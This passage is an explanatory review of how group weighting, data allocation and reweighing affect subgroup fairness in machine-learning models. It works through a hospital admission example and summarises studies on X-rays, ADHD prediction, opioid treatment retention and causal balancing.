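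When the goal is instead to measure a finished model's loss, and losses vary equally in both groups, the most precise estimate of the population's loss comes from a sample with 25% older patients and equal weights. That design has an effective sample size of 10,000, compared with 7,180 for the hospital's weighted records. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that unless each group's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its losses, some other allocation estimates the same quantity more precisely. Weights thus partly make up for having collected the wrong mix, but the estimate is less precise than one from the right mix.

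### Weighting and allocation on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested both remedies on five datasets. For each, they kept the size of the training set fixed, varied the mix of two groups from entirely one to entirely the other, and trained with and without weights that matched the population. They repeated everything ten times.

| Data | Groups | What the model predicted | Effect of weighting |
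|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Animals, vehicles | Travel by air or land | Helped most when one group was almost absent |
| Skin lesions | Under 55, 55 and over | Malignancy | Helped most when one group was almost absent |
| Book reviews (Goodreads) | History, fantasy | Star rating | Raised the loss |
| Online courses (Mooc) | Secondary education or less, more | Earning a certificate | Little effect |
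| US census (Adult) | Women, men | Income above $50,000 | Little effect |

For the photographs and skin lesions, they applied the weights by drawing records more or less often during training. They also tried group DRO on these two datasets, and it reduced group losses more than weighting did. On both, the advantage over ordinary training shrank as the allocation approached its best value. Training without weights on a well-chosen allocation did better than training with weights on a badly chosen one. The models for the courses and the census data were random forests, which are flexible enough that weighting may have little effect.

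The average loss was nearly flat over a wide range of allocations, while the losses of the individual groups often changed considerably. Anyone collecting data can therefore favour the worse-served group within that range without raising the average loss much. However, the average loss on the photographs rose steeply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set.

In another experiment on the course and census data, Rolf and colleagues added group membership and related attributes to the features. Losses then tended to worsen more sharply for groups with few records. They attribute this to the model having to learn the group-specific part from very few people. Including age as a feature helps a flexible model when data are plentiful, but it could therefore make its predictions worse for older patients when there are only 800 of them.

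### When more representative data leaves the gap open

Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, tested whether datasets that better match a population produce smaller gaps between groups. They used six datasets about law students, borrowers, intensive-care patients, Texas government employees, census respondents and crime in local communities. In the main experiments, they drew training sets of 2,000 records, varying one group's share across 200 values from 0% to 100%. They then trained logistic regressions and gradient-boosted trees without using group membership as a feature. They conclude that more representative data rarely gave fairer classifiers.

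When Borza and colleagues drew intensive-care patients at random within each group, raising a group's share improved its AUC or left it unchanged, but the improvement was often too small to close the gap between groups. Some mix of younger and older patients equalised their AUCs, but no mix did so for ethnicity or gender. In the census data, changing the mix by race, age or gender made little difference except when a group's share was near 0% or 100%.

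They also tried a procedure that repeatedly adds records from whichever group has the lower AUC, and it often over-sampled the majority. The model therefore doesn't always perform worse for the smaller group, and a hospital should check which group has the worse results before deciding whom to recruit.

A gap in AUC can be a poor measure of unequal treatment, though. If the members of one group all have similar risks, even a model that predicts every risk correctly will have a lower AUC for them than for a group with a wide range of risks. This may explain some of the gaps that remained. The experiments provide evidence that changing group shares often fails to equalise AUC, but weaker evidence that the models could have served the worse-off group better.

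### Groups that are harder to predict

Borza and colleagues explain their results with a theorem about groups whose outcomes are unequally noisy. Each person has one feature, x, and a positive outcome if x plus some random noise exceeds a threshold. The noise has standard deviation σ₀ in one group and σ₁ in the other, and the training set contains n₀ and n₁ people from them. The expected difference between the groups' error rates is then

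√(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

This is zero when n₀/n₁ = σ₀²/σ₁². If the standard deviation of outcomes were twice as large for older patients as for younger ones, the hospital would need four times as many older patients as younger ones. Older patients would then make up 80% of the records but only 25% of the population, so a representative dataset would leave a gap.

The intuition is sound, but the proof covers a much narrower case than the claim. It estimates a separate threshold for each group from the group's average x. It then calculates the typical distance between this estimate and the true threshold, and treats that distance as the error rate. The calculation uses the standard deviation of the noise where it should use the spread of x.

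More importantly, the calculation leaves out errors that remain even with a perfect threshold. Suppose x follows a bell curve centred on the threshold with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect threshold misclassifies 15% of people if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 25% if it has a standard deviation of 1. No allocation can remove this 10-point difference without making the better-served group worse off, yet the gap is zero in the formula when n₀/n₁ equals σ₀²/σ₁².

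The theorem also explains the experimental results poorly. Its formula implies that some mix of the two groups should equalise their errors unless their noise levels are very different. For a gap to keep the same sign at every mix of 2,000 records, one group's noise variance would have to be about 2,000 times the other's. The gaps by ethnicity and gender are far more plausibly due to a difference between the groups in the errors that no threshold can avoid. The claim that representative data rarely helps therefore rests on the experiments rather than the theorem.

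Nor does the theorem apply to weighting, which cannot move a threshold that a group has to itself.

Borza and colleagues had more success with flexible models. They tested gradient boosting with 1 to 500 trees and depths of 1 to 8. In the census data, the gaps between men and women in AUC and in both kinds of error generally narrowed as the model became more flexible, whatever each group's share of the data. Overall AUC also tended to rise, so the gaps did not narrow through levelling down, but it fell moderately with at least 200 trees of depth five or more. More flexible models did not always help; in the community crime data, for instance, they did not significantly narrow the gaps by race.

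*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits the difference in error between groups into bias, variance and noise. Bias is error from a model too simple to fit the group's pattern, and a more flexible model reduces it. Variance is error from having too few records, and more records from the group reduce it. Noise is error that the available features cannot explain, and new features, such as a test result the hospital didn't previously record, reduce it. Weighting mainly affects bias, by changing which group a simple model fits more closely.

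### Latent separation

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict whether a group's share of the training data matters. They used coloured images of handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They first trained a model on a random part of each dataset. For each attribute, such as gender or the angle of an X-ray, they then continued training on eleven datasets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

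Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy among people with the outcome and the accuracy among people without it. The slope of a straight line fitted to each group's balanced accuracy gives the change as the group's share goes from 0% to 100%. In the main comparison, the slopes ranged from 0 to 14 percentage points. The table gives some of the slopes in percentage points, averaged over the two groups.

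| Data and attribute | Whole model retrained | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: front or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays: portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| X-rays: gender | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays: race | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Skin lesions: source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin lesions: age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Skin lesions: random split | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Comments: mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
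| Comments: mention of gender | 2.3 | 0.1 |

The random split is a useful baseline because a randomly chosen group cannot need data from its own members in particular. In the skin lesion data, it produced a slope of −1.0, so slopes of that size in that dataset are probably noise.

Because the size of the dataset stayed fixed, each record added from one group replaced a record from the other. The near-zero slope for gender therefore means that X-rays of men were about as useful as X-rays of women for diagnosing women. Enlarging the dataset with more X-rays could still help. In the formula from Rolf and colleagues, the first term would be close to zero, but the second could still be large.

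Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for the differences in slope. A group might benefit more from a larger share if it was rare in the first round of training, if the initial model served it badly, or if the outcome was much rarer than its absence. None of these consistently predicted how a group's loss would respond. In the skin lesion data, all three correlations were close to zero, but in the comments, the correlation was 0.93 for initial accuracy and −0.95 for the imbalance between outcomes.

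Their own explanation concerns the internal features that a network passes to its last layer. If these look much the same for both groups, a rule learned from one group should work for the other. If they look different, the model needs examples from each. Alloula and colleagues call the difference latent separation and measure it with the total variation distance. For one internal feature, they sort people into bins and compute

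TV = ½ Σ |share of group 0 in the bin − share of group 1 in the bin|

Suppose a feature is low, medium or high for 20%, 50% and 30% of younger patients, and for 30%, 50% and 20% of older ones. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. A value of 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The researchers compute this distance separately for people with and without the outcome, so that a difference in how common the outcome is doesn't count as separation, and then average over features.

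In the clearest test, a model classified red and green images of digits as odd or even. The separation between digits below five and the rest was 0.17, about twice the separation between the colours, which was close to that of a random split. As predicted, accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply when they became rare in training, while changing the mix of colours had little effect. Both pairs of groups had the same initial accuracy, the same shares and the same proportion of odd digits, so none of the three common explanations could account for the difference.

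### What the separation theorem guarantees

Alloula and colleagues also prove a bound for models that share the same internal features and differ only in the last layer. If the total variation distance between the groups is at most ε, both among people with the outcome and among people without it, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If the internal features have nearly the same distribution in both groups, any last layer's accuracy for one group must be within ε of its overall accuracy. When one last layer replaces another, the change in a group's accuracy can therefore differ from the change in overall accuracy by at most 2ε. If ε = 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, no group's accuracy can change by more than four percentage points.

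The theorem is about changing the records, but its proof does not depend on why the two last layers differ, so it also holds when one of them comes from weighted training. If a group's separation is very low, neither new sample weights nor new records in the last round of training can help that group much without also changing overall accuracy. This is the strongest connection between Alloula and colleagues' work and reweighting, since their experiments did not vary sample weights.

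The theorem guarantees that a group's share matters little when separation is low, but it doesn't establish that the share matters when separation is high. It also requires the distance between the joint distributions of all internal features. Alloula and colleagues instead measured the distance for each feature separately and took the average, which can be far smaller than the joint distance. Small samples, by contrast, inflate the estimate. In the skin lesion data, where the smallest group had 60 images, even random splits had a separation above 0.25, and the resulting bound of more than 50 percentage points is almost uninformative.

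The practical case for measuring separation therefore depends on the correlations. Groups with greater separation tended to have steeper slopes, both when only the last layer was retrained and when the whole model was. When the whole model was retrained or trained from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Most of these correlations are between separation and changes in loss, and loss can change without changing any yes-or-no prediction. For example, when comments were split by whether they mentioned sexual orientation and only the last layer was retrained, the slope in loss was one of the steepest, but the slope in accuracy was zero.

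To test whether separation causes the sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues added a penalty that made the X-ray groups' internal features more similar. Separation fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average slope in accuracy fell from one percentage point to zero, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. This is weak evidence that separation is the cause, because a much less accurate model may respond less to its training data for other reasons, and a separation of 0.87 is still far too high for the theorem to explain the result.

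The most practical test used two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. In both, groups defined by imaging attributes were the most separated, followed by those defined by age, ethnicity and gender. Balancing the data by view or imaging procedure raised average group accuracy by about two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. A hospital adapting such a model would do better to collect enough side views and portable scans than to equalise the numbers of men and women.

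Alloula and colleagues note a limit to that advice. They grouped patients by race only as white or non-white, and a model that is insensitive to that split might still need more data from one particular ethnic group within it.

### Adding records from another hospital

In the experiments described so far, the new records came from much the same source as the old ones. A hospital that needs more records of older patients often has to get them elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied this with records from 12 American hospitals, each with more than 2,000 intensive-care stays. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added as many as 1,000 from another, and tested it on 400 patients from the first.

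Neither the number of patients added from a group nor the increase in its share of the training data reliably predicted whether its accuracy would improve. Choosing hospitals whose patients resembled those of the first hospital didn't reliably help either. For Black patients, adding the best available hospital raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points, adding the worst lowered it by 4.1, and adding the median hospital raised it by only 0.6.

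Some of this unpredictability is probably chance. At one of the hospitals, about 5% of patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would include about 18 of them, and a single patient would change their accuracy by more than five points. Numbers were also small in a second dataset, which Tan and colleagues used to predict deaths in different departments of one hospital. Adding emergency patients to the urgent-care data lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent-care data contained only 17 Black patients. A relationship may still exist even though none is clear in groups this small.

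The changes in accuracy did track the difference between the fraction of a group that the model flags and the fraction that has the outcome, which Tan and colleagues call the mean discrepancy. Part of the connection is arithmetic. If a model flags 30% of older patients and only 10% need admission, at least 20% of its predictions for them must be wrong. Still, the connection suggests comparing admission rates before adding another hospital's records. If that hospital admits older patients far more or less often, its records could lead the model to flag too many or too few of them.

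In the skin lesion archive, Rolf and colleagues found that including one study's images made the model worse on images from the others. That study's 7,401 images, out of 16,965 in the training set, all showed benign lesions, and many contained coloured dots. Training without them, on little more than half the data, raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

### A pilot for predicting whether a group will gain

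Before paying for new records or settling on weights, the hospital can run a pilot with the records it has.

1. Set aside patients for testing. With 300 older patients and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. Testing every model on the same patients makes comparisons between models more precise, but the hospital still shouldn't expect to detect very small gains. This leaves 500 older patients for training.
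2. Vary the weights. Train on all the remaining records without weights, with the population target and with equal shares, and repeat each version several times with different random starting points.
3. Vary the number of older patients. Train without weights on 125, 250 and 500 of them, and keep the younger patients' records the same throughout.
4. Swap records. Keep the total fixed, and replace younger patients with older ones. For a neural network, also measure the latent separation between the age groups and compare it with the separation between random groups of the same sizes.
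5. Try a more flexible model and, if possible, an additional feature.

At each step, the hospital should record the results for both age groups, because a change that improves results for older patients may worsen them for younger ones. The hospital can then use the pattern across the steps to choose a remedy.

| What lowers the older patients' loss | Likely problem | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
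| A larger weight | The model compromises between the groups | Reweighting, or a more flexible model |
| More older patients, but not a larger weight | Too few older records | Collecting older patients' records |
| More records from either group | Too few records overall | Collecting whichever records are cheapest |
| A more flexible model | The model is too simple | Changing the model |
| Only an additional feature | The records lack information | Collecting that feature for everyone |
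| None of these | Noise, or wrongly recorded outcomes | Checking the records themselves |

The third step also allows a rough forecast of how much more data would help. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* fits a curve of the same type as the first term in Rolf and colleagues' formula to results from smaller samples, then extends it to larger ones. Suppose the older patients' loss is 0.700 with 125 of them, 0.650 with 250 and 0.625 with 500. Each doubling lowers the loss by half as much as the one before, so further doublings could lower it by at most 0.025 in total. If the last measurement had been 0.615 instead, the same calculation would give a limit of 0.082. A difference of 0.010 in one measurement, which could easily be chance, more than triples the forecast.

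Rolf and colleagues had this problem when they tested such a pilot on the book reviews. They fitted their formula to 2,500 reviews of each genre and used it to choose the mix for a new training set, to minimize the loss in the worse-served genre. On average, this worked better than population shares or equal shares, and it didn't raise the average loss. But the recommendations varied when they repeated the pilot ten times with different reviews. For a new dataset twice the size of the pilot, the recommended share of history books ranged from 0.01% to 5%. For one eight times the size, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%, although the best share in hindsight was 7%. The hospital would be wise to collect in batches that at most double the number of older patients, and to repeat the pilot after each one.

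## Weights that make group and outcome independent

The weights discussed so far depend only on a patient's group, so every older patient in the hospital's records gets the same weight, whether or not they later needed an emergency admission. Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, also takes the outcome into account. It weights the data so that every group has the same outcome rate, whatever the rates are in the real population. (The name differs by one letter from reweighting, the general term, and many authors use the two interchangeably.)

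### The formula and its target

For a person in group g with outcome y, the weight is

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

In the weight P(g)P(y)/P(g, y), P(g) is the group's share of the records, P(y) is the share of records with the outcome, and P(g, y) is the share with both. If group and outcome were independent, the numerator would equal the denominator and every weight would be 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator by P(g) gives P(y)/P(y | g), the overall rate of the outcome divided by its rate in the group.

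Suppose group A has 200 people, 27 of whom (13.5%) had the event, and group B has 800 people, 80 of whom (10%) had it. The overall rate is 107/1,000, or 10.7%.

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, event | 27 | 0.793 | 21.4 |
| Group A, no event | 173 | 1.032 | 178.6 |
| Group B, event | 80 | 1.070 | 85.6 |
| Group B, no event | 720 | 0.992 | 714.4 |

The weighted event rate is now 10.7% in both groups. The group totals are still 200 and 800, so reweighing does not correct a group's underrepresentation in the data. Weighting to a population target changes the groups' shares but keeps each group's outcome rate. The hospital could do both by multiplying the two sets of weights.

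The reweighted data describe a population in which every group has the same outcome rate. If the real rates differ, no such population exists. A low weighted loss is then no evidence that the model will predict well, although it would be if the weights matched a real target population.

### What the weights do to each prediction

Weights that depend only on the group stop mattering once a model is flexible enough to fit each group separately. Reweighing is different, because its weights vary within a group. If people in a group who had the event get the weight a and the others get b, a model that fits the weighted data learns odds that are a/b times the recorded ones. For group A, this factor is 0.793/1.032 ≈ 0.77. On the log-odds scale, the shift is

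log-odds of the overall rate − log-odds of the group's rate

which is −0.26 for group A and +0.08 for group B. *Reweighting is not Harmless* gives this result for a correctly specified logistic regression that includes group membership. The argument applies equally to any model that can learn each person's risk accurately, so a more flexible model offers no protection. (A neural network that memorises its training data is an exception, since the weights can fade as training continues.)

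In the hospital example, suppose 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones need an emergency admission. The overall rate in the records is then 6.2%, and reweighing gives each admission a weight of 0.31 if the patient is older and 1.24 if the patient is younger. If an older and a younger patient each have a real risk of 30%, the model trained on the reweighted data estimates 10% for the older patient and 35% for the younger one. A hospital that calls everyone whose estimated risk is above 20% will call only the younger patient. Unless the records are wrong about who needs admission, the older patient misses the call only because of age.

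### Which group bears the cost

*Reweighting is not Harmless* measured this effect in simulated data, in which all outcomes were accurate. Each dataset had 10,000 people in two groups, A and B, and three features with the same distribution in both. The event rate was 10% in group B and about 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A, which made up 20% or 50% of the total. This gave six conditions, one of which has the same group shares and event rates as the worked example above. Each of the 3,000 runs trained six kinds of model, with and without the weights, on 7,000 people and tested them on the other 3,000. The models flagged anyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%.

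When group A was the minority and had the higher outcome rate, reweighing a logistic regression raised group A's false negative rate from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. Group B's false negative rate fell by about two points. The gap between the groups narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, with about three quarters of the narrowing due to the rise in group A's false negative rate.

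The next table shows what happened to whichever group had the higher rate.

| Size of the higher-rate group | Its rate and the other group's | Shift in log-odds | Rise in false negative rate, points | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5%, 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5%, 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 | 48 |
| 50% | 10%, 7% | −0.18 | 5.3 | 53 |
| 80% | 10%, 7% | −0.07 | 2.0 | 20 |

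Reweighing pulls both groups' rates towards the overall rate, which lies close to the majority's rate, so small groups lose most. The two middle rows have similar shifts but different results because the effect also depends on how many of a group's cases lie near the threshold. The higher-rate group's losses accounted for 42% of the narrowing when the groups were equal in size and 15% when that group was the majority.

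Reweighing changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for every model and condition. The change is small because the two groups' changes in missed cases nearly cancel. Among 10,000 people, 2,000 of them in group A, the reweighed logistic regression misses about 16 more cases in group A and about 17 fewer in group B. Accuracy barely changes even within group A, because the group loses 154 flags per 10,000 members, of which 82 would have been correct and 72 false alarms.

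The results look far better when the minority has the lower recorded rate. Its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0. A hospital that reads that reweighing helped a minority elsewhere should therefore check whether that minority's recorded rate was lower or higher than everyone else's.

The pattern held for all six kinds of model. When the minority had the higher outcome rate, reweighing raised the false negative rate by 3.9 points with gradient boosting, the smallest increase, and by 6.2 points with penalised logistic regression, the largest. The decision tree's gap was only 0.3 points before reweighing and 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterwards. When the two groups had the same outcome rate, the weights were close to 1 and reweighing had little effect.

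Reweighing did not equalise the share of each group that the model flagged, either. The model flagged group A more often, and reweighing reduced the difference only from 4.1 percentage points to 2.1. This is because the weights remove only the difference between the groups' overall rates, which was 0.34 in log-odds. That is about half of the 0.7 difference between two people with identical features but different groups.

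The unweighted logistic regression had the correct form and its predictions were close to each person's true risk, so the original gap in false negative rates was not a fault in the model. It missed a smaller share of group A's cases because more of them had risks above 50%. Removing such a gap by reweighing replaces roughly correct risk estimates with incorrect ones. *Reweighting is not Harmless* suggests separate decision thresholds when the aim is equal false negative rates, but does not test them.

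The sizes of these effects are specific to the simulation. Its 50% threshold is high for an event that affects about 10% of people, and its features carried no information about group membership, though real features usually do.

### When the recorded rates are wrong

The best case for reweighing is that the groups' real rates are equal and the recorded ones differ because of discrimination or under-diagnosis. Suppose group A makes up 20% of the records and has a recorded rate of 7%, while group B's is 10%. Reweighing sets both to 9.4%. At least three situations could have produced the same records:

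- Group A's true rate is 7%. Reweighing then exaggerates its risk.
- Its true rate is 10%, but doctors missed three in ten of its cases. Reweighing nearly restores the right rate, and slightly understates group B's.
- Its true rate is 14%, and doctors missed half of its cases. Reweighing moves in the right direction but covers only about a third of the distance.

The records alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or reflects missing diagnoses, so deciding whether to reweigh requires other evidence. For postpartum depression, *Reweighting is not Harmless* notes that researchers disagree on whether true prevalence differs by race and ethnicity, and that women from minority groups are less likely to be screened and treated. If their true rate is higher and the records are accurate, reweighing will cause more missed cases among them. If the records omit many of their cases,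 reweighing may find some of the women the health system overlooked.

In *Assessing machine learning for fair prediction of ADHD in school pupils*, Ter-Minassian, Viani and colleagues (2022) used reweighing for the second reason. They linked school and mental health records for 56,258 pupils in south London, of whom 652 had a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Earlier research had found that doctors underdiagnose ADHD in some ethnic minorities, so the researchers assumed that the true rate was the same in every ethnic and language group. They then reweighed white pupils whose first language was English against pupils who were neither white nor native English speakers.

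Before reweighing, the second group's chance of a positive prediction was 0.60 times the first group's in a logistic regression and 0.15 times in a random forest. Afterwards, the reported ratio was about 1 for both models. The logistic regression's coefficient for having English as a first language fell from 0.70 to 0.18, and its coefficient for white ethnicity fell from 0.22 to 0.02. The AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.880 for the logistic regression and from 0.860 to 0.858 for the random forest. The test set had only 82 ADHD cases, so AUC differences of that size could be due to chance.

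These results show that the weights made the models rely much less on language and ethnicity, but not that the models found more children with undiagnosed ADHD. The AUC compares predictions with recorded diagnoses, which Ter-Minassian and colleagues consider incomplete, and they report no false negative rates by group. The ratios of almost exactly 1 also warrant caution, because reweighing makes the ratio of outcome rates 1 in the weighted training data by construction, but in the simulations it left about half of the difference in predictions. A better test would be to assess a random sample of pupils from every group, whether or not anyone had referred them.

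### Predicting who will leave opioid treatment

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) applied reweighing to 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment with medication for opioid addiction in the United States. One task was to predict which patients would drop out early. Black patients accounted for 16% of the episodes and had a higher dropout rate than white patients (60% against 53%). This matches the unfavourable arrangement in the simulations, in which the minority has the higher rate.

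The table gives the percentage of patients whom two of the models flagged as likely to drop out.

| Model and patients | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, patients who dropped out | 82 | 59 | 57 | 62 |
| Logistic regression, other patients | 65 | 42 | 35 | 41 |
| Gradient boosting, patients who dropped out | 79 | 61 | 56 | 60 |
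| Gradient boosting, other patients | 57 | 37 | 30 | 34 |

In the logistic regression, reweighing cut the gap in false alarm rates between Black and white patients from 30 percentage points to 1, while overall accuracy fell only from 61.0% to 60.6%. But for every 10,000 episodes involving Black patients, the reweighed model raised about 920 fewer false alarms and missed about 1,360 more dropouts.

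Whether Black patients gained depends on how a clinic responds when a patient is flagged. If it offers reminders, counselling or help with transport, as Wang and colleagues envisage, a missed dropout means that someone who needed support went without it. If it responds with closer monitoring or suspicion, the reduction in false alarms may matter more. The error rates alone cannot settle whether these patients gained, and readers given only the gap in false alarms would not know to ask.

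The losses were much larger than in the simulations, although the weights were no more extreme. Reweighing shifted Black patients' log-odds by about −0.25, almost the same as for the minority in the simulations, but their false negative rate rose by 23 percentage points instead of 6. This is probably because dropout is hard to predict. The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.96 in the simulations, so many patients had predicted risks close to the threshold and a small shift could move them across it. Reweighing therefore needs particular care when a model predicts poorly.

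Wang and colleagues also tried two alternatives to reweighing. Dropping race from the features reduced the logistic regression's gap in false alarms only from 30 points to 17, because other features carried much of the same information. Setting separate thresholds for Black and white patients closed the gap almost completely. The model then flagged 75% of dropouts in both groups, but also 57% of patients who didn't drop out. A clinic that can handle many unnecessary calls might prefer that to the reweighed model, which finds far fewer of the Black patients who drop out.

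### Searching for better weights

Reweighing calculates its weights from four counts, without considering the model. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, instead searched for weights that worked well with a particular random forest. They still used one weight for each combination of group and outcome, but set the values with a genetic algorithm. It started with 20 random sets of weights between 0 and 2, then, over 50 rounds, combined and altered the sets with the best trade-offs between prediction and fairness.

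They compared the evolved weights with reweighing and with equal weights on 11 datasets, including two on depression around childbirth. Their score is higher when a method produces a range of models that are both accurate and fair. Reweighing did not differ significantly from equal weights, whether fairness meant demographic parity or similar false negative rates. Evolved weights did better on both fairness measures, with a much larger advantage on demographic parity. With accuracy as the other goal, evolved weights significantly beat one or both alternatives on 10 or more datasets for demographic parity, but on only three for false negative rates.

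The comparison somewhat favours the evolved weights, because the score rewards a range of compromises and the algorithm tried up to 1,000 different sets of weights in each run. The other two methods used one set each and varied only the forest's random seed. The result is therefore only weak evidence that Kamiran and Calders's weights are a poor choice for someone who needs a single model.

Demographic parity is also easy to satisfy with a poor model. A model that flags nobody satisfies it perfectly, and a search that is allowed to set weights to zero can find such a model. Saini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people in group A and four in group B, where a positive prediction is desirable. Before reweighting, the model accepts nobody from group A and three people from group B. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody from group A and accepts only one person from group B.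 Nobody is better off, although the difference in acceptance rates falls from 75 points to 25 and accuracy stays at 67%.

### What causes what

Sometimes the aim is to stop a model from relying on a link between an attribute and the outcome that won't hold where the model is used. The attribute can be a demographic group or something like the background of a picture, as when cows in a set of photographs nearly always stand on grass. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) studied when making the outcome independent of such an attribute solves the problem. They define a balanced dataset with exactly the reweighing formula, although they mostly balanced the data by discarding records.

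Balancing provably works under two conditions. Among people with the same outcome, the useful features must be unrelated to the attribute. Among people with the same attribute, all other features must be unrelated to the outcome and to the useful features. These conditions usually hold when the outcome causes the features and the outcome's link with the attribute is purely spurious. An example is recognising a handwritten digit, where the digit determines the shape of the ink.

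The next table shows results on test data without the misleading link. In the digit tasks, the model had to tell low digits from high ones, and the attribute was a band of red or blue noise at the top of the image. In the review task, it had to predict from the text whether readers would find a product review helpful, and the attribute was an artificial change to common words.

| Task and training data | Accuracy, % | Accuracy in the worst group, % |
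|---|---|---|
| Digits, misleading link present | 72 | 38 |
| Digits, balanced | 88 | 84 |
| Reviews, only the outcome balanced | 56 | 9 |
| Reviews, outcome and attribute balanced | 58 | 40 |
| Digits with a second misleading mark, balanced on colour only | 65 | 56 |
| Digits with colour partly set by the digit, balanced | 67 | 0 |

Balancing almost solved the first digit task and also helped with the reviews. In the review task, however, the features cause the outcome, because the text determines whether readers find the review helpful. In such tasks, balancing can create a link between group and features that was not there before. The worked example shows this if we assume that half the people in each group are severely ill. Severe illness carries a risk of 25% in group A and 18% in group B, and mild illness carries a risk of 2% in both, which gives the overall rates of 13.5% and 10%.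 Reweighing reduces the weight of group A's cases, most of whom are severely ill. Severely ill people then make up 48.6% of group A's weight and 50.3% of group B's, although severe illness was equally common in both groups before reweighing.

Because of this side effect, combining balanced data with a second fairness method can work worse than using the second method alone. One common method adds a penalty during training that makes predictions independent of the attribute. On the original review data, the penalty works as intended because the useful parts of the text are unrelated to the attribute. Balancing the data makes them related to it, so the penalty also removes useful information. With similar penalties, Schrouff and colleagues got lower accuracy from balanced data than from the original data, and medium penalties made performance less stable as the strength of the link changed.

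The last row of the table shows what happens when a single feature depends on both the outcome and the attribute. In a medical version of an example from Schrouff and colleagues, half of all patients are older, half of each age group fall ill, and the only feature is whether a patient has seen a specialist. Every older patient has seen one, but among younger patients only those who fall ill have. Group and outcome are already independent, so reweighing gives everyone a weight of 1. Two thirds of the patients who saw a specialist fall ill, and none of the others do. The best model therefore predicts a risk of two thirds for every older patient and an average risk of one third for younger patients, although the true rate is one half in both groups.

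Real data may violate several conditions at once. In the celebrity photographs, about half of the women but only 7% of the men have blond hair. When Schrouff and colleagues balanced hair colour and gender in the training set, accuracy in the worst group rose from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall 84%. Starting from a network already trained on other photographs raised the worst group's accuracy to 73%. They suspect that another attribute, which they could not identify, is linked to hair colour.

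Predicting emergency admissions resembles the review task more than the digit task, because illness leads to admission. That makes reweighing a doubtful choice for the hospital's model, even before considering which group it would harm. Reweighing is more likely to help a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, because the disease determines what the image shows. But if pneumonia is also more common among older people where the hospital will use that model, age is a legitimate reason to predict a higher risk, and equalising the rates would discard that information.

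## Choosing which groups to weight

Weighting the hospital's records by age also changes the mix of income, sex and ethnic background in the data. The direction of each change depends on how that attribute is correlated with age in the records.

### What an age weight does to income

In the hospital's records, low incomes are more common among older patients, so raising the older share to 25% also raised the low-income share, from 28% to 34%. If instead most of the 800 older patients were well-off people who came for planned operations, and only 80 had a low income, the same age weights would lower the low-income share, even with the separate totals for age and income unchanged.

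| Cell | Records | Weighted to population age shares | Weighted to equal age shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, low income | 2,720 | 2,217 | 1,478 |
| Younger, higher income | 6,480 | 5,283 | 3,522 |
| Older, low income | 80 | 250 | 500 |
| Older, higher income | 720 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| All low-income | 2,800 | 2,467 | 1,978 |

When weighting increases the older group's share of the data, the low-income share changes by that increase times the difference between the older and younger groups' low-income rates. The population target raises the older share by 17 percentage points. The low-income rate is 10.0% in the older group and 29.6% in the younger group, so the low-income share falls by 0.17 × (29.6% − 10.0%), or 3.3 percentage points.

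Suppose the hospital must again choose one length for all follow-up calls, and low-income patients need 20 minutes and everyone else 10, whatever their age. The best length is 12.8 minutes without weights, 12.5 with the population age shares and 12.0 with equal shares. The squared error for low-income patients rises from 51.8 to 56.7 and then 64.3. For older patients as a group, it falls from 12.2 to 11.2 and then 10.0, so anyone checking results only by age would conclude that the weighting helped. But the 80 older patients with low incomes do worse, even though each of them now counts three or six times as much.

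Such side effects are most likely for attributes, like income here, that the model doesn't have or is too simple to use.

### Weighting by one attribute in practice

In *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023) found that reweighting had side effects in real patient records. They trained a gradient-boosting model on 14,263 patients of one Florida health system to predict who would have moderate or severe pain the day after orthopaedic surgery; 61% did. They then retrained it with a weight for each combination of one attribute and the outcome, an approach they call reweighing. They measured disparities by dividing a group's rate by a reference group's, and accepted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25.

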